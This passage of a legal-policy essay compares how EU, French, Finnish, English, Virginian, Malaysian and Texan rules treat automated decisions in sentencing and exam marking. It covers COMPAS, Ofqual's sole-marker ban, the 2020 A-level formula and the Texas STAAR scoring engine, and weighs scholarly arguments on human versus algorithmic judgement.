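A French court that refused probation partly because of a COMPAS score would probably break this rule. It could argue, like Roggensack, that it had considered the score without basing its decision on it, but it would have to persuade a higher court that the two differ. The ban depends on what the software evaluates, so it covers a psychologist's table of personality points, if a computer applies it, as well as a neural network. But a program that looks up a sentencing range from the offence and earlier convictions arguably doesn't evaluate personality, so the ban might not apply to a table like the American one, even if the table bound the judge more tightly than a risk score would.

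Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, the criminal justice counterpart of Article 22 of the GDPR, is less strict. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on people or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A country could therefore pass a law that lets software issue fixed fines for speeding.

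If a judge really decides the sentence, Article 11 doesn't apply, even if the judge has looked at a score. A defendant might argue, using the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment, that the score was itself the decision because the judge drew strongly on it. That judgment interpreted the GDPR, so it is uncertain whether the argument would work under the directive. The defendant would also need evidence of how much the judge used the score, which was the difficulty in Wisconsin.

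### Risk scores and legal assistants under the AI Act

Two entries in Annex III to the AI Act matter for sentencing. Point 6(d) covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. In its May 2026 draft guidelines, the European Commission treats criminal courts as both law enforcement and judicial authorities, so either entry can cover the systems they use. National authorities will probably follow this approach, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

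| Tool | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of reoffending for a criminal court | High-risk, 6(d) |
| Supports probation officers' assessments for parole | High-risk, 6(d) |
| Finds similar past cases and suggests text for the decision | High-risk, 8(a) |
| Checks whether a probation officer's risk form is complete | Exempt |
| Sorts earlier convictions and reports into a case file | Exempt |
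| Transcribes hearings | Not covered |
| Helps a defence lawyer write submissions | Not covered |

A program like COMPAS would be high-risk in a European court even though a judge makes the decision, and it couldn't be exempt because it profiles people. A tool can fall under point 8(a) even if it doesn't recommend a result. The point can also cover a tool that an expert uses to prepare a report if the court appointed the expert, but not if the defence hired them.

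Point 6(d) is less clear than the table suggests. The Act prohibits AI that predicts crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The European Commission considers that a tool used on people already detained or convicted isn't based solely on profiling, because verifiable facts link them to a crime. But those facts concern the past crime, not the new one the score predicts. The draft also excludes tools based solely on past criminal behaviour from point 6(d), which is awkward because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. The examples suggest that the Commission wants to include tools like COMPAS, and a provider would be wise to assume that it does.

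According to Recital 61 of the Act, the final decision in court "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital isn't binding by itself, but the Act's duty of human oversight is. Software that only looked up a range in a written sentencing table would probably not count as AI under the Act, so the Act wouldn't require oversight of it, even if national law made the range binding.

### Sentencing recommendations in Malaysia

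In Malaysia, software recommends the sentence itself. A magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu, in the state of Sabah, first used the tool in February 2020, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026). The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems. At first it covered only rape and drug possession and based its recommendations on cases from 2014 to 2019 (SoyaCincau, 2020). The judiciary chose offences it had a lot of data on (GovInsider, *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*).

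The chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak expected the tool to make sentences more consistent. People everywhere complain, he said, that one offender gets a year in prison and another only a fine. The tool's recommendations aren't binding, and judges seem to have felt free to disagree with them. They followed the tool in only a third of cases, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022), which reports an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think-tank. But the tool may still have influenced the other cases. A judge who would have chosen six months might see a recommendation of ten months and settle on eight.

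Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer, was taken aback when a court used the tool to sentence his client. He was uneasy that courts were using it before lawyers, judges and the public fully understood it (The Star, *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, 2022). He also objected that judges consider mitigating factors and use their discretion, while "AI cannot use discretion" (SoyaCincau, *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts*, 2022). The judiciary can answer that the magistrate still has that discretion, but this is convincing only if magistrates look for mitigating facts that the tool didn't ask about.

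The developers removed race from the model to prevent bias. Khazanah's researchers called such measures valuable but not sufficient, and thought five years of data seemed limited. When courts in Peninsular Malaysia began introducing a version of the tool in 2021, judges there had to enter the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record. Nationality and occupation could partly stand in for race. The recommendations on the peninsula also come from past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, another part of the country, which raises a concern similar to the Wisconsin court's about a national sample.

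Three cases that the Oxford institute describes show how courts have treated the recommendations:

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months, later reduced on appeal |
| *Adrian Kheung* (2021) | Causing hurt | Fine of RM800–1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 |
| *Sukerdi* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months, upheld on appeal |

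In *Denis*, the magistrate added two months to deter others, and the High Court reduced the sentence without explaining why. In *Sukerdi*, the appellant argued that the recommended ten months were excessive. The High Court replied that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. It didn't examine how the tool produced ten months, the same figure as in *Denis* for seven times as much of the drug. The two men's records may explain why the figures match, but an appellant couldn't check that without knowing how the tool works.

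Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, discuss linear and logistic regression as possible methods behind the tool. If it does use regression, a company that offered it to a European court could try to avoid the AI Act by citing the same disputed passage on regression that banks cite. The European Commission surely didn't intend to leave a program that recommends prison terms outside point 8(a).

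### Virginia's law on human decisions

Virginia has expressly reserved sentencing to people since 1 July 2025. The Code of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* requires the judicial officer or other responsible person to make all decisions about pre-trial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, and prohibits making any of them "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent courts from relying too much on AI tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

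The law covers "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, so despite its title it isn't limited to AI in the European sense. It lists machine learning models only as one example, so a program with hand-written points also counts. Even a paper form might count, since an algorithm doesn't need a machine. That matters in Virginia, where judges have for years received a points-based risk worksheet for some nonviolent offenders.

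Unlike the statute, the Virginia Judicial System's own policy refers to "artificial intelligence systems", and it doesn't authorise any that make a decision without a human. Someone could argue that a hand-written program falls outside the policy, but the statute would still apply to it.

The statute sets no limit on how much weight a judge may give a tool. Another version of the Virginia General Assembly's bill would have prohibited decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation, but the enacted text leaves this out. A judge who always imposed the recommended sentence would still be involved in every case, so a defendant would have to argue that the judge hadn't really made the decision. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Rules for Generative AI Use* quotes the statute as allowing defendants to raise "any challenge or objection permitted by law" to a recommendation. This keeps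 existing objections available, but it doesn't by itself entitle a defendant to see the weights that Northpointe refused to show Loomis.

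## Exam marking: answer keys, trained markers and examiners

An examiner marking a history essay has much less freedom than a sentencing judge, because a mark scheme sets out what earns credit. Two trained examiners can still give the same essay 14 and 17 out of 25. In England a person has to make that judgement. Ofqual, the exam regulator, seems to accept marking by computer alone only where human experts have decided in advance which answers get which marks.

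### Who counts as an assessor

Ofqual's *Section J*, part of the conditions that exam boards must follow, defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The assessor uses a set of criteria to judge what level a student has reached. Another condition, which Ofqual quotes in its research on training markers online, requires assessors to apply the criteria accurately and consistently, whoever the student is.

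In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to every organisation that awards regulated qualifications to say that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work. Gateway Qualifications, one of those organisations, passed this on in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), which explains that an assessor must be a person who can make judgements, so AI alone can't be one. The rule also covers work that a college marks itself.

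Ofqual (2024) added a second reason in its policy on AI, which was that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. It preferred to be cautious with results that affect people's careers. Better evidence could overcome this second reason, but the first would remain until Ofqual changed its definition, because even a perfect marking program would not be a person.

Ofqual has also appealed to what students expect. In an opinion piece in Tes, it counts marking by trained examiners among their "legitimate expectations". Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*.

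### Answer keys

The 2024 policy takes its idea of AI from a government white paper, which describes AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous". For example, Ofqual does not count computer-based marking as AI when human experts have clearly set the "marking matrices" and the system can't adapt beyond them. If the experts' table gives one mark for "Canberra" and none for any other answer, a computer can apply it.

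Read literally, the definition of an assessor would rule this out too, since no person looks at the answer. The policy doesn't explain how this kind of marking is consistent with the definition. Presumably the experts made the judgement when they wrote the table, much as the shop in the British data protection guidance decided in advance which payment cards its till would accept.

Experts who judge answers in advance have to predict what students will write, and they sometimes miss something. The Texas Tribune reports that in 2026, Texas officials reviewed short typed answers in the state's reading tests and gave about 27,200 students extra credit. A spokesperson gave the example of a student who types "ferst" where the correct answer is "first". The extra credit raised the official ratings of five school districts. The learned model that Texas uses for longer answers had scored none of these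 short ones.

A learned model that an exam board has locked only partly fits Ofqual's example, because it can't adapt but no expert set its weights. Whether it counts as AI hardly matters for sole marking, since the model isn't an assessor either way.

### Four kinds of marking system

*Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that Ofqual published in January 2026, compares four kinds of system. All four are learned models, but they differ in ways that matter to a student who wants to know why an essay got a mark of 14.

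| System | Experts can fully interpret how it produces a mark | Same answer always gets the same output | Training data fully specifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine trained on human-marked answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep neural network trained on human-marked answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model fine-tuned on human-marked answers | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Generative AI using a pre-trained language model | No | Not necessarily | No |

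A feature-based engine measures things that its designers chose, such as the number of words or spelling mistakes, and learns from marked essays how much each should count. Suppose the fitted formula for an essay with *w* words and *s* spelling mistakes is:

$$\text{mark} = 2 + 0.004w - 0.1s$$

A learned model can be transparent. Suppose one starts at 2 marks, adds 1 for every 250 words and subtracts 0.1 for each mistake. An essay of 500 words with 5 mistakes then gets 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 every time, and anybody can check the sum. The model still marks badly, because a student can gain a whole mark by adding 250 words of padding. An examiner who reads the formula will spot this at once, whereas a neural network might reward padding for years before anyone noticed.

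The deep network in the second row is opaque but consistent. Consistency is less useful than it sounds, because a network that gives answers in a certain dialect too low a mark will do so every time.

Language models have one advantage in Williamson's comparison, because a model not trained on marked essays can't learn bias from examiners' marks, though it may pick up other biases from its training data. An exam board could also use one system for many subjects instead of building an engine for each question. Many people would dispute the paper's claim that language models lack true semantic understanding, but most of its argument doesn't depend on that claim.

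Williamson finds that current evidence supports no general case for AI marking in important exams, and that an exam board would need evidence for its own qualification, students and type of question. She doesn't rule out automated marking in principle. The board would have to show that the engine's marks agree with those of human markers and that they reflect the skill the exam is meant to test, because an engine might match human marks by counting words.

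She leaves open how much people should be involved. The board saves little if they mark everything a second time, but if they only watch the statistics, nobody reads most students' work. Ofqual is keener on using AI to check examiners. For example, if an examiner gives an essay 8 out of 25 and the program gives it 17, a senior examiner can reread it, so a person still decides the mark.

The paper mostly describes the current ban as covering AI as the "sole" marker, but once as the "sole or primary" marker. A board that wants AI to mark every script first and examiners to check some of them should assume that it can't, because even under the narrower wording, the unchecked scripts would have AI as their only marker.

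### The July 2026 update

Ofqual replaced the text of its 2024 policy on 16 July 2026. The new summary puts more weight on efficiency, innovation and economic growth but keeps the same five objectives, beginning with fairness for students. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces Ofqual's announcement that its regulatory approach "remains the same", so the ban on AI as sole marker presumably stands. RM, which is adding AI marking to its exam software, notes in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to permit.

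The e-Assessment Association, whose members include exam boards and technology companies, welcomed Ofqual's AI update and called for more practical progress. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that exams have never relied on a single human judgement. Exam boards use double marking and moderation because examiners get tired and drift from the standard. The association thinks the right question is whether AI can make the whole process more accurate and fairer.

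That is a reasonable question, but the association's main evidence does little to answer it. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of answers. If there were 30,000 answers, the AI could have disagreed with the benchmark on up to 2,700 of them. Judging that result requires knowing how often two examiners would have agreed and how far apart the marks were, and the association gives neither figure. The project did refer answers to a person when the AI's confidence was low.

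### The A-level grades of 2020

England's best-known failure of automated grading involved no marking, because the government had cancelled the summer 2020 exams over the pandemic. Ministers asked Ofqual to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. For every A-level subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked the students from best to worst.

Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so in larger classes it used only the ranking. A formula determined what share of each grade the school would get:

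$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

*P* is the share of students who will get grade *k*, and *c* is the share who got it at that school over the previous three years. The other terms adjust for differences between this year's students and earlier ones. *q* is the share of this year's students expected to get the grade, based on exams they took when they were younger, and *p* is the same prediction for the school's past students. *r* is the share of students whose earlier results Ofqual could match.

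For example, a school has a history class of 25, and 20% of its past history students got an A. The predicted share of A grades is 25% for this year's students and 20% for earlier ones, and *r* is 0.8. The share of the class getting an A is then 20 + 0.8 × (25 − 20) = 24%, or six students. If two students get the higher grade of A*, those ranked third to eighth get an A, and the ninth gets a B. The ninth student's work affects her grade only through her rank. At a school with better past results, she might have got an A for the same work. A further step set national grade boundaries, which could change the grades of students near a boundary.

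The formula was too unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for classes of about five students or fewer, and combined them with the formula's grades for classes of up to about 15. This helped private schools, which often have small classes.

Students got their results on 13 August. The process had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades in England, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Some students lost university places. After four days of protests, Ofqual and the government backed down and gave every student the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, compared with about 25% in 2019. Ofqual had been right that teachers would be generous, but that didn't help it explain to an individual student why she should get a particular grade.

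People chose the 2020 formula, as they chose the averaging rule in Robodebt. Some of the formula's numbers came from data, including the predictions based on earlier exams, but people decided, without any fitting procedure, that a school's past results should limit its current students' grades. In its 2024 policy, Ofqual complains that people confuse exam boards' statistical modelling with AI. Under that distinction, the 2020 formula would probably not count as AI.

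### Did a person decide the grades?

Before the reversal, the campaign group Foxglove supported a student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, who threatened to take Ofqual to court, arguing in part that the grades were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which then still applied in Britain. Ofqual denied this, pointing out that teachers had ranked the students and that exam board staff were involved in issuing the grades.

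Teachers' judgement affected the grades, since a student ranked third did better than one ranked ninth. But teachers ranked students before the formula ran and couldn't change its results. The British regulator's 2026 draft guidance does not count supplying an input like this as human involvement. Staff who checked a school's results for errors could have met the draft's test only if they had also considered each student's grade and had the power to change it.

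Under today's British test, the grades in large classes were probably solely automated, while those in the smallest classes were not, because the teacher had chosen them. For classes in between, the answer might depend on how much weight the teacher's grade received. Solely automated grades could still have been lawful under one of Article 22's exceptions. No court ruled on the question, because the reversal removed the reason to sue.

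A human reviewer would also have had little to review, because there was no exam paper. With only the student's rank and the school's past results, the reviewer would have had no better basis for a grade than the formula.

### Automated scoring in Texas

Texas allows software to give final scores for written answers, which England forbids. Since December 2023, a scoring engine has given most of these scores in the English-language versions of the state's STAAR tests. People still score all the written answers in Spanish. The legislature had limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points, which left far more writing to score. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

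The newspaper also reports that the state trained the engine on 3,000 answers that humans had scored in two rounds. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the engine works on the reading and writing tests. The engine measures spelling, grammar, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with features related to meaning. Human scorers work in pairs on essays, and the student gets the sum of their scores. The engine imitates this with two models, one fitted to the first scorer's results and the other to the second's.

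Each scorer can give 0, 1 or 2 points for language conventions. Suppose the first model estimates the chances of those scores at 20%, 50% and 30%, and the second at 10%, 60% and 30%. The engine adds up every way of reaching each total. For a total of 2:

$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.39$$

The student gets 2 because it is the most likely total. A total of 3 has a probability of 33%, and the others are less likely. By the engine's estimate, a pair of people would more often than not have given a total other than 2.

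The agency sends three groups of answers to people, whose score is then final. The first is a random sample of about 10%. The second is made up of answers for which, according to a separate model, the engine is least likely to match a human score. This group should include many borderline cases like this one. The third contains unusual answers, such as those with many words that are new to the engine. In spring 2024, about 28% of 9.7 million answers went to people.

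Some answers, including blank pages, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that mostly copy the passage, get a zero without anyone looking at them. The Texas Education Agency set these limits by hand, so a person checks the learned model's doubtful scores but not the zeros from written rules. This makes sense for a blank page but is less obviously right for a child whose essay consists mainly of long quotations. The agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) had said that answers given a warning code for any of these reasons would go to human scorers.

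The engine also changes during the testing period. The company that runs it refits the models to a random sample of new answers scored by people, tests them on other answers it held back, and rescores everyone's work. Because people carry out the refitting, the engine is a series of locked models rather than a system that revises itself.

### Rescoring and the court case

The agency reports that every question in spring 2024 met its performance criteria. One criterion for short answers is that the engine's rate of agreement with the human score can be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which two people agree with each other. If two people agree on 70% of answers, the engine must match the human score on at least 64.75%.

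Schools have been less satisfied. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), Dallas sent 5,420 tests to be rescored by people in 2025, and 35% came back with a higher score, including 85% of its third-grade tests. Seven students at one high school passed English after the rescoring. Across Texas, scores had changed on about 28% of the 21,600 tests submitted for rescoring by late July.

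Districts choose which tests to send for rescoring, and a rescore can raise a result but not lower it, so these figures don't show that a third of the engine's scores are wrong. Suppose two people disagree about 40% of essays, with the second as likely to score higher as lower. A rescore by the second person would then raise 20% of the first person's scores. The 85% for third grade is hard to explain this way, and the district's superintendent was right to ask about it. A rescore costs $50 if the score stays the same, so poorer families depend on their school to risk paying the fee.

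Thirty-three school districts challenged the scoring, and the Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against them in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). Texas law requires independent experts to find the tests "valid and reliable". The state's experts testified that the tests met this standard, and the districts called no experts. The provisions at issue don't require a person to judge each answer. A scoring engine can therefore qualify in Texas on its results, whereas an equally accurate engine in England would still not meet Ofqual's definition of an assessor.

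Texas officials have resisted calling the engine AI. Kelly Kovacs, a school official, told the San Antonio Report that it was hard to imagine how it wasn't. She was right in that the engine is a learned model, but the validity test applies whatever it is called. According to Texas Scorecard's *TEA ‘Encouraged’ by 2026 STAAR Results for Grades 3-8* (2026), the state plans to replace the STAAR tests, so the argument may soon move to a new exam.

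### Exam marking under the AI Act

Point 3(b) of Annex III to the EU's AI Act covers AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at every level of education and vocational training. It includes systems that use the results to steer a student's learning, so a program that scores a pupil's algebra and then chooses the next lesson can be high-risk even if it never gives a grade.

The engine in Texas would almost certainly be high-risk if a European school system used it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this would be true even if a teacher approved every mark. Software that only sorts scanned scripts by question might be exempt as a narrow procedural task. A program that suggests marks does much more than that, and it may also profile students, which would by itself rule out the exemption.

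An answer key is not AI under the Act, and Ofqual does not count it as AI for its own purposes either. The marking formula that is vulnerable to padding is harder to classify. If its developers used linear regression, they could cite the disputed passage that banks rely on for their scorecards.

The 2020 A-level formula would also be hard to classify. It evaluated learning outcomes, but people had chosen its steps, and much of it was simple arithmetic on past results. A European country that graded its students this way might be able to argue that the formula wasn't AI, in which case the Act would not require anyone to oversee it.

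## Do the legal distinctions hold together?

Five kinds of software make a fair test of these laws: a points table written by a committee, a scorecard fitted to old cases, an expert system built from specialists' rules, a neural network locked after training, and a model that updates itself every night. In this test, each one does a job that the law in question regulates, such as deciding a benefit claim in Finland or marking an exam in England. The decision is serious, involves no sensitive data and leaves no room for discretion.

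The table shows, for each pairing, whether the law requires a person to take part in the first decision or, under the AI Act, to oversee the software. A question mark means a good lawyer could argue for the other answer.

| System | AI Act (high-risk use) | French ruling | Finland, section 53e | Ofqual's policy | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written points table | No | No | No | No? | Yes |
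| Fitted scorecard | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
| Expert system | Yes? | No | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| Locked neural network | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-revising model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row because Article 22 depends only on the part a person took in the decision. The "yes" becomes "no" if one of the article's exceptions applies. The French and Finnish provisions are national laws of the kind that can supply an exception, which is why an office in Helsinki can lawfully use a points table to make decisions without a person.

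One entry in the points table is doubtful, because Ofqual accepts computer marking where experts have fixed the marks in advance, but its definition of an assessor, read literally, requires an assessor to be a person.

The laws disagree more about the expert system. Under the AI Act it probably needs oversight, because the European Commission counts chaining rules together as inference. France and Finland would probably let it decide alone, since people wrote its rules in advance. Finland is less certain to allow a system like MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, in which each rule had a number for how strongly the evidence supported its conclusion. The Finnish government excludes techniques based on probabilities, and those numbers are similar to probabilities. Ofqual's policy could be read as allowing or excluding the expert system, because experts set the rules, but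 a program that combines them into a mark nobody listed does more than apply an answer key.

For the fitted scorecard, the answer in the AI Act cell depends on the disputed passage about logistic regression. The ICCL makes two arguments for "yes" that seem sound. First, Recital 12 describes AI as going beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of the three should be enough. Second, the Commission's paragraph 45 describes the exempt systems as adjusting themselves to compute more efficiently, whereas fitting a scorecard adjusts the model that makes the decision. France would probably accept the scorecard if an official had examined and adopted it. Finland probably wouldn't, because a summary of old cases isn't a legal reason. Ofqual wouldn't either, because no expert set the marks.

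The locked network's legal status is in doubt only in France. The network doesn't change, but the authority may be unable to explain its results in the detail that the ruling requires.

These laws appear to rank the scorecard and the expert system in opposite orders, so they can't all be using one scale from plain rules to AI with different cutoffs. If the banks are right about the Commission's guidelines, the expert system is AI and the scorecard isn't, which puts the expert system further along the scale. But Finnish law probably exempts the expert system and bars the scorecard, which puts the scorecard further along. The laws must therefore address different concerns.

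### The case for treating written rules differently

The best defence of the distinction starts with who is entitled to make a rule. Sundsvall had the legal power to set a 3 km limit for its school buses. Before applying, residents could read the limit and complain if they thought it too strict.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) explains how American administrative law treats general rules and individual cases differently. An agency makes general rules publicly, after people have had a chance to comment on a draft. It decides individual cases after giving the person notice and a hearing. Once a public rule has settled a question, people can't reopen it in their own hearings. This is fair if they had a chance to object earlier. When a fitting procedure picks a cut-off overnight, they have no such chance, and a hearing won't make up for it if nobody there can explain why the cut-off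 is 2.8.

In *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes code-driven systems, which apply an interpretation of the law that somebody settled beforehand, from data-driven systems, which predict outcomes from past cases. Predicting what officials or judges would do is different from deciding what the law requires. In a later essay, *Code-driven law*, she warns that code fixes one reading of a rule, leaving no room to reinterpret it when an unforeseen case comes up, while data-driven systems carry past decisions into the future.

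Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams, in *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making* (2019), divide systems in the same way and compare examples from several countries. They conclude that automation can both enhance the rule of law and detract from it. Their work therefore supports asking which kind of system an authority uses, but does not justify rule-based software in every case.

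Another argument is that written rules treat like cases alike. Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes a version of it in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), saying that applying rules consistently removes capriciousness. Consistency alone doesn't separate written rules from learned models, since a locked network can be perfectly consistent too. But a written rule also provides a published list of the facts that make two cases alike. Two ten-year-olds who live 2.9 km from school get the same answer under the distance rule, whatever else differs between them. A network guarantees the same answer only if every input is the same. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites image-recognition research in which tiny changes to the input changed the classification.

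### When the author had no authority

Citron's own examples weaken the defence, because some of the worst come from rule-based software. She found that programmers routinely change rules when they turn them into code. Colorado's benefits system imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients on Medicaid, which broke state and federal law. It also asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. The people who wrote these rules had no authority to make them, and the public could neither see the rules nor comment on them.

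So the argument from authority applies to a written rule only if someone with the legal power to adopt it did so, and the code matches it. Citron wanted agencies to publish their source code, as Sundsvall did, and to keep an audit trail that records which rule the software applied at each step.

Automation can also distort policy before anyone writes the software. Citron reports that computer specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate. If a law lets software decide alone only where there is no discretion, an agency that wants to save money has a reason to abolish the discretion. The agency would still comply with the law, but a claimant who could once have explained an unusual situation would face a fixed limit.

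Software that only assists officials can have a similar effect. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* argues that a system officials must use can constrain their decisions much like a rule if it makes some permissible results harder to reach. Suppose a form lists six reasons for granting an exception but omits a seventh permissible one. The caseworker still makes every decision, but the form's designer has in practice ruled out the seventh reason.

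### Judgement on both sides of the line

Opponents of the distinction point out that choosing a written rule takes judgement, just as training a model does. This judgement is explicit in section 53e of the Finnish law, whose condition Job Market Finland's *Instructions and support* translates as rules based on the applicable law and "prior discretion".

Huq makes the corresponding point about learned models. People choose the type of model, the data and the labels, and they adjust the model when its results look wrong. He concludes that no decision is purely a machine's. A right to a human decision must therefore concern *when* a person takes part, and it requires someone to act after the software has dealt with the individual case. By that standard, a committee's points table and a neural network are in the same position, because people did their work on both before the software dealt with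 the case.

Huq's account still leaves out one difference. The committee decided that a missed payment subtracts 3 points, and its members can defend or be ashamed of that choice, whereas the designer of a network chose a method for finding such numbers and may never have looked at them. Most of this difference disappears if an official examines and understands the finished model before adopting it, though understanding it gets harder the more weights it has.

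### Formulas against experts

A separate objection is that sending decisions to a person can make them worse. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, published by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well. William Grove and colleagues did a similar review of 136 studies in 2000, and only 8 clearly favoured the experts.

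Robyn Dawes found something stranger in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). One of his examples concerned 90 graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois. Judges tried to predict the students' first-year grades from ten facts about each, including test scores. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A regression fitted to some of the students reached 0.57 when tested on others. Dawes then simply added the ten facts up:

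$$\text{score} = z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_{10}$$

Each *z* is how many standard deviations the student is above or below average on one fact, with the sign chosen so that a higher value should mean better grades. Nobody fitted weights to the grades, and the correlation was 0.60.

This is close to a hand-written points table in which everything counts equally, and it beat both the judges and the fitted formula. Dawes attributed this to experts being good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. The research mainly supports using a formula, though people often cite it in favour of learned models. Once somebody had picked sensible facts, the source of the weights made little difference. If that holds for credit, accuracy can't easily justify a law that treats the committee's scorecard differently from the statistician's.

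In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more strongly on human involvement as the stakes rise, even though there is good evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. An authority that complies with such a law by replacing an accurate formula with an official's impression may jail more of the wrong people as a result.

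But these studies need a later outcome to predict, such as a student's grades at the end of the year or whether a borrower defaults. No later event shows whether a child living 2.9 km away was entitled to a bus pass, because the municipality's rules define who is entitled. So Meehl and Dawes's argument is strong for credit, diagnosis and bail, but barely applies to most pension claims.

### Whether human reasons are any clearer

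Huq doubts that people and neural networks differ in general in their ability to explain a decision, although supporters of human decisions often say that only people can. Nobody can inspect an official's thoughts, and officials often can't say how they reached a conclusion. He cites a study of American asylum cases in which the relevant facts explained only about a third of the outcomes. The state also makes many decisions without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

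Software has an advantage over human officials here, because an auditor can run a locked model on the same claim a thousand times and change one fact each time, such as the applicant's postcode. The same test wouldn't work on an official, who would get tired and remember earlier versions of the claim.

This argument works better for an auditor than for the person who received the decision. Loomis couldn't run COMPAS with different answers, because the company kept the program secret. Huq sets such secrecy aside as not unique to machines, since companies also use contracts to stop employees from revealing what they know. That is a poor answer for a defendant, because it would be unacceptable for a judge to send someone to prison and say that the reasons belonged to a private company.

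Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforced by testing and auditing the whole system instead of reviewing single cases. He discusses Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious employee investigated and found the mistake. Huq argues that the useful question is whether the system was flawed, and that a reviewer who fixes one case leaves the flaw in place for everyone else.

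Robodebt supports him, since the department went on averaging incomes after a tribunal member had ruled against the practice. But the scheme also shows why single cases matter, because it collapsed when one claimant went to court. An authority that audits its system but refuses to look at individual complaints loses some of its best evidence about what is going wrong. An audit the following year would also have been too late for Taylor, who needed somewhere to live that month.

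### Facts about groups and facts about a person

People also object that software judges them by the behaviour of others. Huq accepts this objection only for findings about what somebody has already done. A prediction can reasonably rest on group data, because nobody has individual evidence about the future.

Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone in another room who knows this can reasonably believe that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a better reason to believe it, because she would normally have noticed if the screen were another colour, whereas the statistic would be the same either way. Huq thinks this difference matters when the state assigns responsibility, since a penalty that doesn't depend on what people did gives them no reason to behave well.

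Huq applies the point to learned models, but it applies equally to Robodebt. The averaged income for a given fortnight was the same whether someone had earned A$1,000 or nothing in it. As evidence of that fortnight's earnings, it was as weak as the statistic about the screensaver, even though people had written the averaging rule. A law meant to ensure that accusations rest on individual evidence should therefore require that evidence directly, rather than rely on whether people wrote the software's rules or the software learned them from data.

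### What a human judge might add

Some defences of human judgement don't depend on accuracy or explanation. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the argument that machines should replace people because people decide badly. They say decisions about people involve "special emotional and moral considerations" that this argument leaves out.

One of these considerations is what a decision expresses. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it also expresses condemnation. If he is right, a program could choose the right prison term and still leave part of sentencing undone, because it is doubtful that its output condemns anyone. A court might answer that the state does the condemning and the program only calculates how much punishment to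 impose, though this is easier to accept for a fine than for ten years in prison.

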